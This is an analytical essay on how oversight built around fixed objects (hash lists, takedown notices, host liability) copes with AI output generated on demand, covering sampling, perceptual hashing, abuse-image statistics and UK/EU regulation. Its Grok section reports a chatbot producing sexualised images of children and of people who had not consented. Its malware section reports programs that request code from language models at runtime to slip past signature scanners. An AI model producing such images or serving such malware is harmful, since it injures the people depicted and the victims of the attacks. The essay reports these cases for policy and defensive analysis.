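# Oversight built for fixed objects and AI output generated on demand

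## What inspection needs and what generation on demand removes

Most controls on dangerous or illegal information work by inspection. Moderators check uploaded pictures, export officials check technical drawings, suppliers of synthetic DNA check the orders they receive, and auditors check products before they reach a shop. Inspection requires something to look at, and generative AI systems do not always provide it, because they produce text, code or images only when someone asks, and the output may be gone a minute later.

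An illegal image that investigators already know about stays on a server until somebody deletes it. Everyone who opens the file sees the same picture, so a program can check it, and any copy of it, against a list of known images. The police can also call the server's owner. By contrast, a chatbot's answer to a question about how to do something dangerous doesn't exist until someone asks. Another person who asks the same thing will probably get different wording. If the first person reads the answer once and closes the window, and nobody kept a copy, it survives only in that person's memory.

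The image is a *static artifact*, which persists unchanged, so people can find, copy and compare it. The chatbot's answer is a *transient output*, which only the requester sees and nobody has to keep. It comes from *on-demand generation*, in which the system produces new text for each request instead of fetching a stored page. The usual steps of inspection may not all fail for such an answer, so the questions are which ones do, in what circumstances, and what could replace them.

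### Four steps and four properties

The rules for pictures, blueprints and products differ in almost every detail, but most follow the same sequence. An inspector obtains the object, identifies it, compares it with a rule or a list, and acts on whoever holds it, for example by deleting the file or stopping the shipment. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* describes the sequence on social media as "detect, remove, sanction the user". The commentary concerns Grok, the AI system built into the social network X, and argues that this sequence misses the point when the platform's own system makes the picture. Moderators can take down each image, but the system can still make more.

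For the sequence to work, the object needs four properties, which people rarely spell out because a file or a crate has all of them:

- It exists beforehand, so an inspector can look before anyone uses it.
- It persists, which leaves time for a slow comparison, a second opinion or an appeal.
- It is the same for every viewer, so one judgement covers every copy.
- It has a holder or a location, so there is someone to question and somewhere to send an order.

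Inspection probably depends on copies being identical more than people recognize. A reviewer who has judged an image once has in effect judged every copy of it, and it is hard to see how anyone could afford to moderate a large platform otherwise.

Advice that leaves no object behind, such as a telephone call or a chat with a consultant, is much older than AI. But a consultant remembers the conversation and a court can summon them, while a model retains nothing of a conversation unless someone stores it. The volume is also new. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reports more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes export rules as "designed for discrete transfers of static information". A chatbot tailors each answer to one recipient, and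 the exchange leaves little evidence that an outsider could find independently.

Inspection can be done without a lasting object, though. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this kind of work, grew out of product certification for traditional manufactured goods, but its definitions are now much wider. It defines inspection as examining an "object of conformity assessment" and determining whether it meets stated requirements. The object may be a product, a process, a service, a system, a design or even a person. It defines an audit as gathering information about the object and evaluating it against requirements set in advance, and surveillance as repeating the assessment so that an earlier verdict stays valid.

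An inspector who cannot examine every answer might instead examine the system that produces them, and keep examining it. The core of that system is a fixed object. A trained model consists of *model weights*, a very large set of numbers in a file, which exists before any answer is generated, persists afterwards, and has a holder. But because of how a model produces text, examining the weights supports only statistical conclusions about the answers.

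### How a model produces an answer

A user or a program sends the model a *prompt*, meaning the request and any material attached to it. The *provider*, the company that runs the model, usually puts its own standing instructions before the prompt, for instance to adopt a certain tone or refuse certain subjects. The user normally does not see these instructions, and the provider can change them at any time.

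The model then takes all of this text and computes a probability for every *token* in its vocabulary, a token being a word or a piece of a word. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Once upon a time there was a", it spreads over many candidates. The software draws one token at random by these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole computation for the next token, until it draws a marker that ends the answer. Engineers call the drawing *sampling*. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. At zero the software should always take the most likely token, and above zero chance plays a part. No finished answer exists until this procedure ends. Each draw changes the text that the next one depends on, so a single different token early on can change the rest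 of the answer.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that in theory makes the answer fixed. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which one model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the date of Feynman's birth. At token 103, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", and further splits followed.

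This happens because computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. A busy server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost equal probabilities, a difference in the last digits is enough to change which one ranks higher. The wording one user receives therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service.

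He's team rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer mattered, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The repeatable software was slower, however. On a separate test job, its improved version took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. A provider can therefore remove the variation between answers to an identical prompt, but few users send identical prompts, and other sources of drift remain. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists changes of hardware and software libraries, as well as new versions of a model that a provider may release under the same name without announcement. Even someone who knows the exact prompt still cannot count on recovering the answer it produced last month.

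### How many answers there could be

Suppose the model has only two reasonable tokens to choose from at each step, and an answer takes 200 steps, perhaps 150 words. There are then 2^200 possible answers, or about 10^60. If a billion people each asked the same question a thousand times a day for a century, they would collect about 4 × 10^16 answers, a tiny fraction of the total, so nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

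Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, treated generation as a path through a branching tree and measured how widely the tree branches. Their branching factor is B = exp(H/N), where H is the entropy (the total uncertainty) of the model's answers to a prompt and N is their length in tokens. A tree that splits B ways at each of N steps has B^N endpoints, so B^N serves as the effective number of answers.

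The results depend heavily on the task. On science and mathematics exam questions, with the temperature lowered to 0.6, models tuned to act as assistants had a branching factor of only about 1.2 to 1.3. Over 200 steps that gives between 7 × 10^15 and 6 × 10^22 answers, and the lower figure is smaller than the number those billion users would collect. For story writing, in one series of models, the factor was 4.05 before tuning and 2.17 after it, and even the lower factor gives about 2 × 10^67 answers over 200 steps. So 10^60 is a fair illustration for open-ended writing but far too high for exam answers. Both figures also treat all answers as equally likely, whereas in the Feynman test the most common answer appeared 78 times in 1,000.

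These are counts of wordings, and the ideas vary much less. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to a request for a metaphor about time, and reported that they fell into two clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examined the same data and instead found one dominant metaphor and many distinct, rarer ones. It also found that the original threshold for counting responses as alike was too lenient, since between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in reply to the same prompt still passed it.

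Variation in wording is a much bigger problem for inspection that checks outputs against a list than for inspection that relies on judgement. A program that looks for exact copies treats a thousand rewordings of one dangerous recipe as separate items, while a chemist who reads them can see that they are the same recipe. But even the chemist may miss a rare harmful answer, because a sample of typical answers may not include it.

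### Hosted, saved and private

An inspector's options depend mostly on where the model runs and what happens to an answer after the model generates it. Most cases fall into one of three situations.

A *hosted model* runs on the provider's computers. People use it through a website or an app, and programs use it through an *API*, an interface for sending prompts and receiving answers. Every request and answer passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can ordinarily check both and keep a *log*, a stored record of the exchange. Outsiders cannot see the exchange. *Generative AI as Digital Media (2025)* argues that moderation is likely to work much better here than on social media, because one company both makes the content and enforces the rules. This argument rests on structure rather than measurement, but the structural point is sound. A photo host first receives a picture when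 somebody uploads it, whereas the provider of a hosted model has access to content as it is generated.

The second situation begins when someone saves or shares the output. It then has a location and a fixed form, so the older methods can be applied to it, though no list of known items will contain it yet. Users do not always fully intend this. ChatGPT for a time let users make shared conversations discoverable by search engines, and the magazine Fast Company found nearly 4,500 of them in Google's results before OpenAI withdrew the option, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. According to Fortune (2025), Meta's AI app published shared chats to a public feed that Google also indexed, and many of the users had not realised it.

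The third is a model run privately. A person can run an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, on their own machine, with no provider to filter or record the text it generates. The weights are public and static, but the answers stay with the user, who may or may not keep them.

### How long an answer lasts is partly a choice

How long a hosted model's output lasts depends largely on settings and contracts rather than on the technology. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* states that, by default, chats stay in the user's account until the user or an employer's policy deletes them, after which the company schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal duties. OpenAI may also keep a copy of a "temporary" chat for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

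A court can extend these periods. In its copyright suit against OpenAI, The New York Times obtained an order that made the company keep consumer chats and API traffic it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) gives 26 September 2025 as the end of that obligation. The order did not cover business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose prompts and answers OpenAI never stores. Whether a record of an exchange survived could therefore depend on the customer's agreement with OpenAI.

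Other providers sell transience as a feature. Proton, the Swiss company behind the AI assistant *Lumo*, promises to keep no logs of questions or replies and encrypts saved conversations so that only the user's device can decrypt them. Meta went further in May 2026 with Incognito Chat, which it announced in *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI*. Meta's servers process the conversation inside a sealed environment that, the company says, even its own staff cannot look into. The service does not save conversations, and messages disappear by default. In August, TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) still raised open questions about how anyone could verify this.

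Incognito Chat is a hosted model, but if its sealed environment works as intended, Meta cannot record anything the user types. Cross-Border Data Forum's *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, a summary of an analysis by the legal scholar Theodore Christakis, calls this protection architectural rather than contractual, because Meta has given up the ability to read the chats, while other companies only promise not to. In that case, Meta is little more help than the publisher of an open-weight model to anyone who wants to examine an answer afterwards. It can still run a filter while the answer is being generated, because automated moderation continues inside the sealed environment.

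## Matching files against lists of known material

Platforms usually check for illegal images, including generated ones, by hash matching, which compares each upload with a list of pictures that somebody has already judged. This method depends more heavily on lasting objects than most controls do, because it can only recognise a picture that is already on the list.

### From one judgement to a shared list

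The process starts with a person looking at a reported picture and deciding whether it breaks the law. In Britain, this is done by analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to get child sexual abuse material off the internet. According to the *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025*, they assessed 451,210 reports that year, confirmed that 311,610 contained abuse material or led to it, and added 317,101 images and videos to the charity's list.

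The list contains a *perceptual hash* of each picture rather than the picture itself. This is a short code that stays nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. A cryptographic hash would not work here, because changing one pixel changes the whole code. Several algorithms compute perceptual hashes, including Microsoft's PhotoDNA and PDQ, which Facebook released for anyone to use (*Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer*, 2019).

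PDQ first shrinks the picture by averaging small areas. It then applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad regions of light and dark down to fine detail. It keeps a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that describe the broad patterns. Each of these 256 numbers becomes 1 if it is above their median and 0 otherwise. The result is 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal characters. Recompression mostly disturbs fine detail, so it changes few bits.

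Organisations can share hashes, whereas sharing the pictures themselves would spread the abuse further. Facebook pointed out that a hash is enough to tell whether two files are the same or similar, even without the original.

A platform that has the list computes the hash of every upload and counts the bits in which it differs from each entry, a number called the *Hamming distance*. PDQ's documentation, as quoted by a software library on pkg.go.dev, recommends treating two hashes as a match at a distance of 31 or less, so up to about an eighth of the bits may differ. The platform can then remove the picture without anyone having to see it. The British culture ministry (DCMS) stressed this advantage in *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material as new laws force porn sites* (2026).

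### Why accidental matches are rare

If two pictures have nothing to do with each other, each bit of one hash should agree with the corresponding bit of the other about half the time, as if someone had tossed a coin. The number of differing bits then follows a binomial distribution:

- mean = 256 × ½ = 128
- standard deviation = √(256 × ½ × ½) = 8

The threshold of 31 is about 12 standard deviations below the mean, since (128 − 31) / 8 ≈ 12. The exact binomial probability of a distance of 31 or less is about 8 × 10^-38. A platform that compared a billion uploads with 317,101 entries would make about 3 × 10^14 comparisons and should expect about 3 × 10^-23 accidental matches, or effectively none.

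That figure is too optimistic because real pictures are not random like coin tosses. Pictures of a blank wall and an overcast sky have so little structure that their hashes may match even though the pictures are unrelated. PDQ therefore computes a quality score, and its documentation recommends discarding any hash that scores 49 or less. Even when the matching works perfectly, the list can be wrong. If an analyst misjudges a picture, every platform that uses the list will remove every copy.

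The precision also depends on the threshold. If a platform accepted distances of up to 80, about one innocent picture in 3,300 would match something on a list of 317,101 entries, even on the coin-toss assumption.

Amazon seems to have accepted a similar trade when it scanned data for training AI models, preferring to report too much rather than miss something. The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the company scans with "an over-inclusive threshold", so that a large share of its flags are false positives.

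### The first copy of a new picture

The hash of a newly generated picture differs from each entry on the list by about 128 bits, as the hash of any unrelated photo would, so the first upload passes. Suppose someone posts a new illegal image on Monday, another user reports it on Wednesday, and an analyst confirms it and adds its hash on Thursday. From then on, any platform with the updated list can block further copies, whoever posts them, as easily as it blocks copies of a listed photograph.

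Matching has never caught new photographs the first time they appear either, but generation could greatly raise the share of pictures that are new. If a model makes a separate picture for each viewer and nobody reposts them, each judgement an analyst makes covers one file instead of thousands of copies. A picture that its maker never uploads doesn't reach a platform's check.

Matching can still help when a user uploads an existing picture to an AI service and asks for an altered version. The upload is a static file, so the provider can compare it with the list before running the model.

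### What the counts measure

How much of the material in circulation is new and synthetic? The published figures give only a partial answer, because they count different things.

IWF analysts classed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Videos accounted for 3,443 of these, against only 13 in 2024, as the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos* reports. In the first half of 2026 the charity identified 6,310 AI-generated images, 40% more than the 4,512 it found in all of 2025, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. These newer figures cover still images only, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) notes. (For 2025, the separate image and video counts add up to 74 fewer than the combined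 total.)

The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives smaller figures: 193 reports in 2024 and 491 in 2025. One report can contain many pictures.

AI material grew steeply but remained a small part of the IWF's work in 2025. The 8,029 items equal about 2.5% of the 317,101 that the charity added to its list that year, and AI videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 videos it judged criminal. These figures count only what analysts found. They exclude pictures that people generated and kept to themselves, so they don't measure how much people are generating.

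The American figures are far larger, but most of them measure something different. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which received 21.3 million reports from companies and the public in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The work never stops*. Of these, 1.5 million had some link to generative AI, up from 67,000 the year before, according to its *Generative AI (GAI)*.

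Amazon filed 1.1 million of those reports after scanning training data, so the total does not show a surge in synthetic abuse imagery. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society examined the 380,000 reports Amazon filed in the first half of the year. They came from hash matches to known images of real victims, and Amazon stated that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. The hash matches are hard to reconcile with the company's remark about false positives, since a falsely flagged file is not a known abuse image. Whether or not some reports were false positives, nearly three quarters of the year's "AI" reports came from checks on existing files.

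NCMEC sorts most of the rest by type:

| Type of report, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Users working on or altering an abuse file with AI, no text prompt included | more than 145,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little information to tell how the user employed it | more than 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from an uploaded file and a text prompt | more than 30,000 |
| Abuse material that companies found in training data | more than 12,000 |
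| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | more than 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | more than 3,000 |

More than 175,000 of these reports involve a file that a user supplied or worked on, and only about 7,000 fall under generating or possessing the finished material. Companies can report only what they detect, and they detect files best, so the ratio may reflect their tools more than their users' behaviour. It therefore does not establish that most misuse starts from an existing file, which would make matching more useful.

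Companies are also poor at recognising synthetic material among the files they report. From January 2023 to December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies labelled just over 11,000. The report form has had an option to mark files as AI-generated since October 2023.

### Judging pictures that nobody has listed

A program has to assess a new picture's content to catch it on its first upload. A *classifier* learns from many examples that people have labelled, then scores each new picture on how likely it is to belong to the category. The platform acts on pictures that score above a threshold it chooses. The picture doesn't have to be on any list, so a classifier can flag a generated image before an analyst has seen it.

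A classifier flag is much weaker evidence than a hash match, though. A match means the upload is almost certainly a copy of something an analyst has examined. A high classifier score means only that the upload resembles illegal pictures, and so may a family's beach photo or legal pornography with a young-looking adult. An unusual illegal image may score low.

*Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures*, a commentary from the Society for Computers and Law, points out that setting a tool's threshold to catch more material usually makes it flag more innocent material too. Because nearly all uploads are innocent, even a low error rate produces many wrong flags. A careful platform therefore needs people to check the flags, and loses some of the work saved by judging each picture only once.

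The SCL commentary also objects that an automated tool has only the post and perhaps some other data from the platform, while whether anyone committed an offence may depend on facts found elsewhere. This seems a serious problem for detecting fraud or grooming. It matters less for abuse images, where the picture itself usually supplies most of the evidence.

### Britain's new rules

Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, now recommends both methods. Its codes of practice, which set out how companies can meet their duties under the Online Safety Act, already included hash matching for child abuse images. On 16 November 2026, Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026) extended this recommendation to more services, including pornography sites that host users' uploads, and added hash matching for terrorist content. It also recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified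 abuse images.

The government laid the measures before Parliament the same day, as DCMS announced. They would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* (Martin, 2026).

Martin reports that the duty to look for unseen material falls on large platforms and applies only to content that users share publicly. In encrypted chats, where a platform can't read the messages, the revised guidance lets the platform judge a whole group by its profile picture, its description or coded terms that a police report supports. Ofcom acknowledged that even this may interfere significantly with users' privacy.

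Some campaigners wanted Ofcom to go further and require client-side scanning, in which software on the user's phone or computer checks a message before it is encrypted. Ofcom replied that it "does not have powers under the Act to regulate devices". Section 121 does allow Ofcom to order a company to use accredited detection software, including on private messages. However, the accuracy standards for accreditation came into force only in September 2026, and Ofcom has not announced any accredited tool.

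The rules on unseen material apply to a generated picture once someone posts it publicly. They would let a platform stop the first public copy, which a list cannot do, but they don't cover a picture that stays on its maker's computer. Ofcom also recommends banning users who generate abuse material, as well as those who share it. To enforce that, a service must learn that a user has generated such material, which is much easier if it runs the generator itself.

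Ofcom dropped a plan to require automatic detection of fraud and, as Martin reports, expressed "a high degree of confidence" only in tools for abuse images. It will consult next spring on technology for a broader range of harms. Its limited confidence so far suggests that classifiers are not yet a general replacement for lists.

### Malware that requests its code

Antivirus software has long used the same method on programs. An analyst examines a malicious file and extracts a *signature*, such as a distinctive sequence of bytes or a hash of the whole file. The antivirus company sends the signature to its customers, whose scanners look for it in every file. As with pictures, the list doesn't protect the first victim of a new malicious program. Malware authors have varied their files from copy to copy for decades, so antivirus companies long ago added tools that monitor how running programs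 behave.

Google's November 2025 threat report described malware that requests code from a language model while it runs. One program, PROMPTFLUX, prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite the malware's source code. Google considered it experimental and not yet able to compromise a victim's device or network. Another, PROMPTSTEAL, queried a hosted open-weight model for commands to collect documents and system information, then executed them. Google attributed PROMPTSTEAL's use against Ukraine to APT28, a Russian state hacking group, and said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

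A scanner that examines such a file before it runs can't find the generated commands because they don't exist yet. Even if an analyst recovers them later, a signature for that exact wording may not match the next set. This is the same problem as with the new picture, except that the new material arrives after the file has passed inspection.

However, the rest of the program is still a static file. It has to contain or fetch the instructions it sends to the model, and analysts can write a signature for those parts. The commands also have to do something on the victim's machine, such as copying documents, and monitoring software can detect those actions no matter how the model worded the commands. The program also has to reach a provider, which can refuse to answer. PROMPTFLUX sent its requests to Google's model, so Google was able to disable the accounts and other assets behind it.

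## Takedown duties and liability for hosted content

Hash lists and classifiers can find illegal items without a complaint. Much of the law on online content instead depends on someone seeing an item and objecting to it, a procedure called *notice and takedown*. Suppose a woman finds a faked nude picture of herself on a forum. She sends the operator the page's address, a moderator looks at the picture, and the operator deletes it. If the operator ignores her, it loses its legal protection, and she can take legal action against it as well as the person who posted the picture.

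The law protects hosts from liability because they can't read everything their users post. If a host were liable for every post from the moment of upload, it would probably delete anything doubtful or shut down. The law therefore excuses a host for material it doesn't know about, but only until it receives a notice about that material.

### Content from someone else

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protects a hosting company from liability for illegal material if the company has no actual knowledge of it, or removes it quickly once it knows. The protection covers only "information provided by a recipient of the service", meaning content from a user. A notice of illegal content under Article 16 should explain why the item is illegal and give its exact electronic location, such as a URL.

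Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, is more generous. It stops courts from treating a website as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", and for most claims the protection survives a notice, so the website may leave the material up. (Copyright has its own takedown procedure, and Section 230 doesn't affect federal criminal law.)

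Much depends on the word "another". The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a defamatory paragraph seems responsible for at least part of it. The company could reply that the user's prompt caused the paragraph, or that the claims came from other people's websites, but the model still composed the wording. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested as much at the 2023 Supreme Court hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, though a judge's remarks at a hearing are not binding.

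The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 added a federal takedown duty for intimate images published without the subject's consent, including realistic AI forgeries. Since May 2026, platforms have had 48 hours from a valid request to remove the image, and they must make reasonable efforts to find "known identical copies". The request has to identify a depiction published on the platform and help the platform locate it, so the removal duty begins only after publication, even for AI forgeries.

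Britain adopted the same deadline in April 2026 in the Crime and Policing Act, which gives platforms and search services 48 hours to act on a report of an intimate image (the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime*, 2026). Ministers may also set up a register of such images, which platforms would have to remove and keep off their services. Like the hash lists for abuse material, the register would help only with images that somebody has already reported.

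### A private answer under the same procedure

Suppose a man gives a chatbot a photo of a colleague and receives a fake nude, which he never posts. Only he sees the picture, so nobody complains. If the colleague found out, she would have no web address to put in a takedown notice. The provider could delete the saved conversation, but the man may have kept a copy, and the same prompt would produce a new picture that a search for identical copies would miss.

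Some private answers do reach a person with a reason to complain. A user who receives dangerous medical advice can report it, and a politician who asks a chatbot about their own career can object to an invented scandal. But deleting that one answer achieves very little. The complaint is useful mainly as a bug report, because the provider has to change the model or its filters to prevent similar answers.

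Hosts act on takedown notices to keep their protection from liability, but a chatbot's provider probably has no such protection to lose, because its own system composed the answer. The provider may therefore be worse off than a host, since it might be liable for the text much as a newspaper is for its articles, with no grace period for removal. The person harmed would still have to learn that the answer existed and prove what it contained, which may be impossible if nobody kept a record.

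### Grok's images on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could use a short text prompt to have its chatbot, Grok, alter photos of real people. Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok undressed children in the pictures, put them in sexualised positions and sometimes showed them suffering physical harm. The images then spread on X, so the same service both generated and distributed them.

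Vergnolle writes that Grok generated at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This figure is an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. The group examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok made on X over 11 days, and scaled up the results. It estimated that about 3 million images were sexualised, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so sampling error alone could make it a fifth too high or too low, and "at least" is too strong. The New York Times estimated that Grok made 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. Both estimates cover images on X and don't include those people made in private.

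Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later, according to its February update (Ofcom, 2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, followed on 3 February. Just Security also reports a probe by French prosecutors and pressure on X from regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and India.

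X acted much faster than the investigations. By 15 January it said it had stopped the Grok account from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change but kept its case open. But Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (October 2026).

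Ofcom also announced an audit of the service for February and March, in which its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert. On 14 October it narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and the related complaints procedures. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), unverified accounts had been able to see age-restricted pornography in certain conditions. X fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

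At that date Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice, which sets out the breaches it believes it has found. It promised another update before the end of the year. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Commission had not decided its case by 3 December either.

The EU case may depend on what X should have examined before anyone complained. The DSA requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual reports X had published assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission agrees, it can penalise X for failing to examine Grok, even if X removed each picture promptly.

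### Attaching the duty to the generator

A Just Security commentary argues that a company's legal duty should cover what its AI tool can generate, because removing individual images doesn't address the cause. Platform law separates the tools a company provides from the content users make with them, but Grok combined the two. If a trivial prompt reliably produces an unlawful image, the commentary argues, offering that capability without restrictions should itself count as a violation, much as product liability law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a dangerous design.

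The volume of images supports this argument. Three million pictures in 11 days is about 190 a minute. At that rate, Grok would have made another 545,000 sexualised images in the 48 hours a platform now has to deal with one report. Many of them may have been lawful, but no complaints department could have kept up. A change to Grok could at least prevent future images.

Just Security also objects to X blocking certain prompts only in some countries. Someone in a country without the block can make a picture of a British woman, and it can circulate in Britain within minutes. Just Security therefore recommends that X apply the restrictions worldwide. That would be sensible for abuse images, which have few defenders anywhere, but much harder to justify for political satire that one government forbids.

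Blocking by country also makes enforcement harder. Ofcom can ask a court to restrict a service only while the breach continues. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Griffiths (2026) points out that a site can end the breach by blocking British users or going offline, and later return. Griffiths, who directs Ofcom's online safety work, suggests orders that would also cover services no longer in breach.

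Grok is an awkward example for an argument about images generated on demand, because so many of its pictures were public. They had web addresses and viewers, and victims could find them, so takedown could at least start. Public sharing also gave Ofcom its jurisdiction. Its investigation concerns X as the place where the pictures spread. In February, Ofcom said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, which X's sister company xAI provides. Ofcom's powers would therefore differ between the two services, even if a user got the same illegal picture from each.

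The Grok case shows that takedown can be too slow for a generator that publishes at high volume. It is weaker evidence about private output, where the argument for a duty on the generator is stronger because nobody is in a position to send a notice. Moderators can delete Grok's published pictures like any other post, but the pictures still differ in some respects from ordinary hosted content, since X would have trouble arguing that a picture its own chatbot made and posted was simply "provided by a recipient of the service".

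Another objection is that general-purpose generators are dual-use, meaning the same ability has legitimate applications. Just Security replies that this is a poor defence when the harm is severe and foreseeable and proportionate controls could reduce it. This seems right for sexual images of identifiable people, because a provider can restrict them and leave nearly all other image editing alone. The commentary suggests that regulators might later apply the same reasoning to malware, impersonation, disinformation and instructions for making dangerous substances. That is a much bigger step, because a security engineer may need the same code as a criminal, and a provider often can't tell which of them is asking.

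The harder objection is that blocking requests may also block lawful speech. An adult may have consented to an intimate picture, and the picture does not show whether they did. When a host removes a post, the person who posted it can appeal and argue about that particular item, but when a provider blocks a request, the item never exists, so it is hard to show that it would have been lawful.

The provider also needs to know in advance what it must prevent. In *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, Smith (2026) argues that people subject to regulation should be able to predict with reasonable certainty what compliance requires. Smith is discussing Britain's online safety law in general, but the point applies especially to a duty that covers outputs that don't exist yet. A narrow duty can meet this standard. Child abuse images, for example, are illegal whatever the user's purpose, and a provider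 doesn't have to weigh their value as speech. A duty to prevent "harmful disinformation" gives a provider much less guidance about what to block.

Legislators have so far mostly chosen narrow duties. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of such a system (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so it applies even if no one publishes an image. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

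In practice, the EU ban on AI nudification apps requires providers to build in adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, Kitson (2026) reports in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, though the ban's literal wording might seem to threaten any general image model that someone could misuse. A day after the ban began, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge a law, but a regulator clearly still has to reach the people who run the sites.

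Britain's Crime and Policing Act instead makes it illegal to make, possess or supply certain generators. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that models optimised to create child abuse material were not previously illegal. Such a tuned model is a file, so police can find it on a seized computer even if its owner has deleted every picture it made. However, Osborne Clarke describes the child abuse offence as covering things made or adapted for that purpose, which probably does not include a general-purpose system such as Grok.

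British law already covered private generation in other ways. Since 6 February 2026, it has been an offence to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request its creation, even if nobody shares it. The ICO can also investigate the generator itself, because making a fake picture of a real person uses personal data. It is investigating whether X and xAI had suitable safeguards against generating harmful images.

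### ChatGPT as a search engine

The DSA's duty to assess risks does not depend on anyone finding a particular item, so it suits a chatbot better than takedown does. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings it under the Act's strictest rules. The threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function over the six months to 31 March, according to Search Engine Journal.

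According to the law firm Slaughter and May, from January 2027 OpenAI must assess systemic risks every year and before it releases features likely to have a critical effect on them. These risks include the spread of illegal content, threats to civic debate and harm to users' mental well-being. OpenAI must also reduce the risks it finds, submit to independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Slaughter and May expects this to be harder for a chatbot than for older services because models and features change often.

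The designation may not cover most of what people do with ChatGPT. If a user asks for the candidates in a local election, the search function answers and the DSA should apply. If the user then discusses whom to vote for, the DSA may not apply, according to Stan (2026) in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, which draws on reporting by Politico. That would exclude conversations where a misleading answer might matter most.

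Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, are more hopeful. They note that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to have separated its functions. The DSA requires a company to assess its service together with "related systems", and they think the chat function could qualify as one. They also mention that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network but not its messaging, which seems to favour a narrower reading.

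Vergnolle relies on the same phrase, "related systems", to argue that X should have assessed Grok. If the Commission defines it broadly in the Grok case, OpenAI would probably struggle to leave conversation out of its own assessment. The reverse may also be true.

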